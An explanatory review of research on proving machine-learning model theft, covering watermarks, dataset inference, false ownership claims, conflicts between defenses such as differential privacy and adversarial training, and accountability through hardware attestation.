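The thesis concludes that dataset watermarks are reliable only for large datasets with at least 30 classes. The results in the table differ slightly, since 30 classes were enough only with the improved check, and ten were enough when each had 5,000 images. The API check worked in every case, which is odd because full access should make checking easier. But the API check gives no probability of error, so a judge would struggle to decide how much weight to give it. A thief who has the dataset could also recognize that the judge's queries come from it and answer them at random.

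### Mistaken accusations

Dataset inference, a fingerprinting method by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, needs no planted errors. Like membership inference, it relies on models making more confident predictions on their training examples. The owner adds increasing random noise to some private training images and some public ones, and records how much is needed to change the suspect model's prediction for each. If it takes clearly more noise to change the predictions for the private images, the suspect model probably learned from them, either directly or through a stolen model.

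In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a flaw in the original tests of dataset inference. The "innocent" model in those tests had been trained on the same public images used to calibrate the method. Szyller and colleagues split a set of 50,000 photographs into halves and trained one model on each. The second model was trained on none of the first owner's images, but dataset inference classified it as stolen. With only ten private images, the test put the probability of such a result arising by chance at about 10⁻⁸. Revealing more images made the false evidence of theft look even stronger.

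They also analyzed a simplified case in which a linear model separates two classes and each example contains a weak signal and *D* dimensions of noise. If the owner has *N* training examples and reveals *k* of them, the probability of accusing an innocent model is

1 − Φ(√(*kD*) / (2√(2*N*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. With *N* = 50,000, *D* = 10 and ten revealed examples, this is 49 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. With 10,000 revealed examples it is still 31 percent, and a company that showed a judge 10,000 patients' photographs would have a privacy problem of its own.

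Dataset inference can also miss real thefts. Szyller and colleagues simulated a thief who had the owner's entire dataset and used adversarial training, which makes a model's answers harder to change with noise. This almost eliminated the difference between private and public images, so dataset inference did not identify the model as stolen. The model's accuracy fell from 73 to 60 percent on a 100-class task, but only from 92 to 86 percent on a ten-class task, a loss some thieves would accept.

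The false accusations are harder to excuse because honest competitors can easily have similar data, for instance if they buy photographs from the same supplier.

### Accusations made in bad faith

These errors happen when the accuser is honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, a paper presented at a security conference in 2024, showed how a dishonest accuser can produce them on purpose. Szyller and Asokan were among the authors, and DAWN was among the schemes they attacked. The accuser does the following:

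1. Train a model for the same task as the future victim's, plus a few helper models, on similar data.
2. Alter 100 images slightly so that all of these models give the same wrong answers to them.
3. Register the altered images and wrong answers as a trigger set, with a timestamp.
4. Wait for a competitor to release a model, then accuse the competitor of theft.

The altered images are adversarial examples, so they will probably fool the competitor's model too.

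Timestamps stop a simpler fraud, in which the accuser collects inputs that a competitor's finished model gets wrong and registers them as a trigger set. That trigger set would have a later date than the model. In the new attack, the accuser doesn't need to see the competitor's model and can register the trigger set before the model exists. The early date is genuine and makes the false claim more convincing. DAWN's confidence of 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴ doesn't help either, because it covers only matches that happen by chance, and these are deliberate.

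Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, found that all followed a pattern open to this attack, and tested six. The result depends on how many matches the judge requires. A strict judge requires at least as many matches as the least similar of several known copies produces. A moderate judge requires the average of the results for known copies and innocent models. The table shows the hardest case for the accuser on a set of small color photographs, where the innocent model had a different design and different training data. Dataset inference has no trigger matches to count, so its row gives a score from 0 to 100 for how differently the model treats private and public images.

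| Scheme | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark by Yossi Adi and colleagues | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE, a watermark tied to the model's main task | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Watermark by Zheng Li and colleagues | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Fingerprint by Nils Lukas and colleagues | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 |

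A judge using the moderate threshold would have ruled against the innocent owner under all six schemes. With the strict threshold, DAWN prevented a false ruling here but failed on larger photographs, where the innocent owner's model matched 87.6 percent of the planted answers, above the threshold of 82 percent. Li's scheme prevented one only because its strict threshold was 100 percent, which would let a real thief escape by changing a single answer. For dataset inference, the "strict" threshold is the lower of the two because models that weren't copies but were trained on similar data scored higher than real copies.

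The attack also worked on a commercial product. The researchers trained a model on public photographs of celebrities and used it to falsely claim ownership of Rekognition, Amazon's service for identifying facial features. Rekognition gave the wrong answers they wanted for about 68 percent of the images, enough for the strict judge to rule against Amazon under each of the five schemes that count matches. Its dataset inference score was 99.9, also far above the threshold.

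For the small photographs, the attack took about three hours on one graphics processor, mostly to train ten helper models. An accuser whose own model had 75 percent accuracy could convince the moderate judge that they owned one with 86.3 percent. The accuser needs data similar to the victim's, so a model trained on rare private records may be safer.

Liu and colleagues propose that the judge check the accuser's trigger set or create a new one. To check it, the judge can train several independent models and reject any trigger set that makes them all look stolen. An accuser could try to fool these models too, so the judge should limit the number of claims or charge for them. The check also depends on timestamps, because without them the accuser could tailor the trigger set to one competitor's model, and the judge's models would not look stolen.

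Having the judge create the trigger set is more thorough, but for watermarks the judge must then be involved every time a company releases a model, even if no dispute follows. With fingerprints, the judge can wait until there is a dispute. Neither version works for DAWN, whose trigger set comes from clients' queries, or for dataset inference, whose training data the accuser can manipulate in advance. DAWN's clients could sign their queries to show that the owner had not altered them, but a dishonest owner could recruit a client to help.

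A company worried about false claims could also protect itself with adversarial training. In one test, this cut the innocent model's matches from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, but it lowered accuracy by about three points and made training take 3 to 30 times as long. The reduced match rate is still above the moderate threshold for Adi's watermark. It also seems unfair to make innocent companies bear the burden of guarding against false accusations. The judge's checks put more of that burden on the accuser and look like the better remedy, but Liu and colleagues still consider an efficient general solution an open problem.

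Other researchers have since studied false ownership claims. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that these claims also succeed against three fingerprinting methods, and proposes "targeted" fingerprints meant to resist them. Fixing the wrong answers in advance is probably not enough by itself, because EWE and DAWN both do this and still failed.

### After the doctorates

Szyller's thesis won best-dissertation awards from Aalto and the Finnish AI Society. Szyller's later research at Intel Labs included provenance and ownership, according to the profile page *Sebastian Szyller*. Szyller now leads the Trustworthy and Adversarial Computing Lab at Aalto. *Atlas*, a 2025 paper written with Marcin Spoczynski and Marcela Melara, presents a framework for tracking a model's provenance through its life cycle. Records made during development don't depend on how a suspect model responds to a judge's queries, which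 avoids much of the trouble with trigger sets. They are more useful for showing where an honest company's model came from than for exposing a thief, who has no reason to keep honest records.

Another 2025 paper, *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examines ways to check whether a language model has really forgotten something. The researchers found that soft token attacks, like dataset inference, gave unreliable evidence about a model's past. Such results help explain why Szyller now argues for formal guarantees.

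Atli Tekgul's recent argument about mobile networks, like the thesis, is about realistic attackers. A phone network's technical limits constrain an attacker much as a lack of data constrains a thief in federated learning.

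## How defenses interfere with one another, 2022 to 2026

A company worried about both theft and evasion might watermark its mole classifier and also use adversarial training. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 models to test whether such combinations work.

They tested three ways to show ownership: an ordinary watermark with a trigger set of 100 images, radioactive data with marks on a tenth of the training images, and dataset inference, which embeds no mark. They paired each with adversarial training and with DP-SGD, the most popular method of differentially private training, at ε = 3. They called a pair a conflict if combining the two methods lowered accuracy on ordinary or adversarial images by more than 10 percentage points, or lowered the watermark's match rate by more than 30 points.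 To avoid a conflict, radioactive data and dataset inference also had to keep a clear signal, which for radioactive data meant a value of at least 0.01.

| | Digits | Clothing | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark matches, watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Watermark matches, with differential privacy | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Watermark matches, with adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
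| Accuracy on adversarial images, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Accuracy on adversarial images, with a watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Radioactive signal, alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| Radioactive signal, with differential privacy | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Radioactive signal, with adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Three of the six pairs failed: the watermark with either defense, and radioactive data with adversarial training. Dataset inference worked with both.

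Differential privacy ruins the watermark because the two make opposite demands on training. At each step, DP-SGD computes a gradient *g*ᵢ for every example, which is the change to the model that would reduce its error on that example. It then changes the model by the average of

*g*ᵢ × min(1, *c* / |*g*ᵢ|)

plus random noise, so no example can contribute more than the limit *c*. A teapot labeled "melanoma" contradicts the rest of the data, and the model can learn it only through unusually large changes. If the teapot's gradient is 20 times the limit, DP-SGD keeps a twentieth of it. Radioactive images get through because thousands of them push the model in the same few directions, and the small contributions add up.

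Adversarial training erases radioactive marks because they are small alterations much like the ones it makes to every training image. The ordinary watermark survives, but it makes the model easier to fool. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the watermark's randomly labeled trigger images create pockets of wrong answers close to ordinary images, so an attacker can fool the model with a smaller change.

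The limits the researchers chose affect these verdicts. Thirty matches out of 100 would still be strong evidence by ordinary statistics, since a ten-class model that was not stolen would match that many about once in 40 million tries. But a judge following DAWN's rule requires more than half. The table also shows matches on the owner's own model, and a stolen copy might keep fewer. On the pictures of animals and vehicles, differential privacy alone cut accuracy from 92 to 38 percent, so it is not very reassuring that ownership methods reduced it only a little further.

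Weakening one defense to help the other did not produce a good compromise. Training on the trigger set separately, without DP-SGD, worked better: matches returned to 97 percent for digits and 99 percent for clothing, though only to 67 percent for animals and vehicles. Szyller and Asokan question whether such a model still counts as private. It should if the trigger set contains nothing private, because training on that set alone cannot reveal more about the private data than the model already did. Separate training did not resolve either conflict with adversarial training.

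The conflicts are harder to avoid when several companies build one model. A company might buy "radioactive" photographs, which are marked so that models trained on them can be identified, and rent a training service that adds its own watermark. If the company then uses adversarial training to protect the model against evasion, it erases the supplier's marks, and the service's watermark weakens that protection. Szyller and Asokan therefore want suppliers to say in advance which training methods are incompatible with their products.

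In slides on the paper, the Secure Systems Group called ownership verification "brittle" when combined with other defenses. Dataset inference appears to be the exception, but owners cannot simply switch to it because it produced a false positive on a model trained on similar data.

### Predicting side effects

Testing every pair of defenses soon becomes impractical, and a defense can also affect risks that no other defense on the model addresses. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) proposed a way to predict such side effects. ("SoK" means "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey.) The paper won a distinguished paper award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

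Its central conjecture is that overfitting and memorization underlie these interactions. The paper measures overfitting as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorization concerns a single record, with input *x*ᵢ and label *y*ᵢ:

mem(*i*) = Pr[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, trained with record *i*] − Pr[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, trained without it].

If a mole classifier recognizes a rare mole 90 percent of the time when its photograph is in the training set and 20 percent of the time when it is not, the photograph's memorization value is 0.7. A model can memorize a few unusual records without overfitting much overall.

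Duddu and colleagues list ten factors that influence one or both. For each defense and each risk, they use earlier research to record whether it increases (+) or decreases (−) with each factor. Matching signs suggest that the defense raises the risk, and opposite signs suggest that the defense lowers it. The table applies this method to adversarial training and membership inference.

| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Suggested effect on risk |
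|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | + | − | Lower |
| Length of the "tail" of rare classes | − | + | Lower |
| Number of input attributes | | | |
| Priority of stable features over accidental ones | + | − | Lower |
| Smoothness of the training objective | + | | |
| Difference in the model's behavior between datasets, such as training data and new data | + | + | Higher |
| Difference in its behavior between groups of people | | | |
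| Difference in behavior between models | | | |
| Distance of training records from the boundary between classes | + | − | Lower |
| Model capacity, or number of parameters | + | + | Higher |

In published experiments, adversarial training made membership inference easier, even though four of the six shared factors suggest a lower risk. The guideline still predicts this result correctly because, when factors disagree, an expert picks the dominant one instead of following the majority. For most inference attacks, the dominant factor is the difference in the model's behavior. That choice is reasonable here because adversarial training widens this difference by making the model memorize altered versions of its training photographs.

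Some of the opposing factors also matter little. The plus sign for training-set size means only that adversarial training works better with more data, and adversarial training does not itself add any photographs. It does change which features the model learns and how far the training records lie from the boundary, and both changes suggest a lower risk. The framework has no formula for weighing them against the dominant factor, so someone who already knows the answer can easily find a factor that explains it.

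Predictions about untested pairs of defenses are better evidence. Duddu and colleagues tested two such predictions, using census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year for both.

They predicted that training a model to treat demographic groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output, because the output would differ less between groups. With ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84 to 78 percent. They also predicted that the benefit would shrink with more attributes, and it disappeared with 20 or 30.

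The other prediction was that explanations, which show how much each attribute influenced an answer, would help an attacker infer the makeup of the training data. The attacker had to tell whether women made up half of the training records or some other share, and for most shares did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy also rose with the size of the model, from 48–53 percent on the smallest network to 70–74 percent on the largest, depending on the type of explanation.

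The attack should weaken as the number of attributes increases, and its success fell from 65–81 percent with 15 attributes to 50–60 percent with 35. But the largest network in the size test used all 42 attributes, and the attack did better on it than with 35. The test also compares the attack on explanations with guessing, not with an attack on the model's ordinary answers. It therefore shows that explanations leak information, but not that a company which already publishes its model's answers would leak more by adding explanations.

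Two correct predictions are weak evidence, since random guessing would get both directions right one time in four. Duddu and colleagues chose these pairs because they already had code for both the attacks and the defenses. They report that the guideline agrees with most of the interactions in their survey, but they drew the factors from the same research literature, so some of that agreement is expected. They also say that their list of causes may be incomplete, that the evidence shows correlation rather than causation, and that predictions need expert judgment. The framework is useful for deciding which combinations to test first, but the tests are still necessary.

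The framework by Duddu and colleagues is weakest on model theft. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães found in *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) that adversarially trained image classifiers are easier to copy. The copies were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of ordinary models and took less than three quarters of the queries. Model capacity is the only factor in the framework that links adversarial training to theft, and it suggests the opposite effect. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few factors to predict this interaction. An owner who uses adversarial training to protect against false ownership claims may therefore make the model easier to steal.

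### Choosing defenses that work together

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, returned to pairs of defenses and looked for a quick way to tell which are compatible. An existing rule says that two defenses work together if they act at different stages: before training, during it or after it. Szyller and Asokan's results contradict this rule, because radioactive data acts before training and adversarial training acts during it. Duddu and colleagues' method, Def\Con, adds a check on whether the later defense undoes the earlier one:

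1. If both defenses act at the same stage, they conflict only if the later one changes the whole model or the whole dataset, because that would overwrite the earlier one's work.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier one relies on a weakness in the model. If it doesn't, the pair passes.
3. If it does, the pair fails when the later defense removes that weakness, and passes otherwise.

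Adversarial training followed by DAWN passes the compatibility check because the two defenses act at different stages and adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness. In a test on clothing images, the stolen copy gave DAWN's planted answer for every trigger input, and the protected model classified 80 percent of adversarial images correctly, compared with 77 percent for adversarial training alone.

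A trigger-set watermark fails when the owner later fine-tunes the model on clean images to remove the effects of poisoned data. The watermark is a backdoor, a hidden response to particular inputs, and fine-tuning removes backdoors whether an attacker or the owner put them there. Watermark matches fell from 99.9 to 10.2 percent on the clothing pictures, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

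Def\Con correctly predicted seven of eight combinations with known results, while the rule based on stages alone predicted four. Def\Con's one mistake was to reject the combination of radioactive data and differential privacy. This is a weak test of the method because Duddu and colleagues refined it using earlier research, and six of the eight results come from Szyller and Asokan's paper.

The 30 new combinations are a fairer test, and Def\Con predicted 27 correctly. Duddu and colleagues report a score of 18 for the older rule, but their breakdown of its predictions adds up to 16. Most of the combinations were compatible, so approving all of them would have scored 22. Def\Con's main advantage is that it identified five of the eight conflicts, while the older rule identified none.

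All three of its mistakes were missed conflicts. These are the more dangerous kind of error, since a company could deploy a combination that doesn't protect it. In one case, pruning a face classifier to remove backdoors cut its accuracy on adversarial images from 37 percent to zero. In another, dataset inference stopped working after fairness training, although it had worked with both defenses in the 2022 paper. Changing the settings fixed only the third conflict, between DAWN and a data watermark.

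Duddu and colleagues also built five combinations of three defenses to show that the method extends beyond pairs. They used only two image collections. Def\Con does not predict how much a combination will reduce accuracy. They left out ten pairs in which both defenses act during training, including adversarial training with differential privacy, which a medical company might well want.

The group also wrote software for running such tests. *Amulet* (2025) presents an open-source Python library that groups interchangeable attacks, defenses and measurements by risk. Researchers can use it to look for new interactions, and companies can use it to compare defenses on their own models. According to the Secure Systems Group, Intel helped fund it.

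### Attackers who help one another

All this work assumes that attackers act separately. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*. Suppose a fraudster sends the mole service thousands of altered photographs to find one that it misclassifies. The failed attempts are useless to the fraudster, but a competitor could buy them, along with the service's answers, and train a surrogate model on them. A detector such as PRADA, which examines each client's queries, would miss the competitor because the competitor sends none.

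Attackers can also cooperate at different stages. Someone who supplies training data can add records that make the model respond more distinctively to the data it was trained on, which helps a client with membership inference. Duddu and colleagues predict such combinations by matching what one attack changes or reveals with what another needs, and they tested five new ones. For attacks during training, they reuse some of the memorization factors. For attacks on a finished model, they look at what the attackers know, such as how closely their data resembles the training data.

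### From interactions to accountability

The group came to these questions through its work on model ownership, when Szyller and Asokan found that other defenses could break methods for proving theft. Later frameworks extended the question to privacy and fairness. Duddu's poster *Unintended Interactions in Protecting ML Models* calls interactions "meta-concerns", meaning overarching problems that appear when a company deploys a model. Asokan used the same term in the title of the 2025 talk that discussed DeepSeek and model copying. The term fits both subjects because a watermark that works in a laboratory is of little use if it fails when combined with the other defenses in a deployed product.

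The first half of Duddu's thesis, *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems*, defended in June 2026, covers the three kinds of interaction: side effects on other risks, conflicts between defenses and cooperation among attackers. The second half adds the problem of accountability, or how to prove that a company did what it says. In particular, it deals with checking the model cards and data cards in which companies describe a model's accuracy, training data and safeguards.

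Duddu considers two kinds of software proof inadequate. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but they are too inefficient because training a network involves a huge number of calculations. The other approach uses machine learning to infer a property from the model's behavior, such as whether its training photographs covered all skin tones. Duddu found these checks ineffective and easy to evade.

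The thesis therefore turns to property attestation with a trusted execution environment. In outline, it works like this for the mole company:

1. The company loads its photographs and an agreed program into the protected area of a processor.
2. The program trains the model there or measures the property in question, such as the share of photographs for each skin tone.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains the result and a hash identifying the program.
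4. The regulator checks the signature and the hash, without seeing the photographs or the model.

The thesis presents this as an efficient and effective alternative to software proofs. The same method could show that a company had applied a particular defense and tested it for interactions, which connects the two halves of the thesis. The regulator must trust the chip's manufacturer, however. The method also doesn't verify the inputs, so if the company mislabels the skin tones before loading the photographs, the processor will sign a count based on the false labels.

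While an undergraduate at IIIT-Delhi, Duddu interned with Antoine Boutet at the French institute INRIA and with Reza Shokri at the National University of Singapore. Both study privacy, and the 2023 framework draws on Shokri's work on membership inference. Duddu then went on to a master's degree and the doctorate at Waterloo, both under Asokan. In June 2026, Duddu's homepage still gave doctoral student as the current position and listed no next post.
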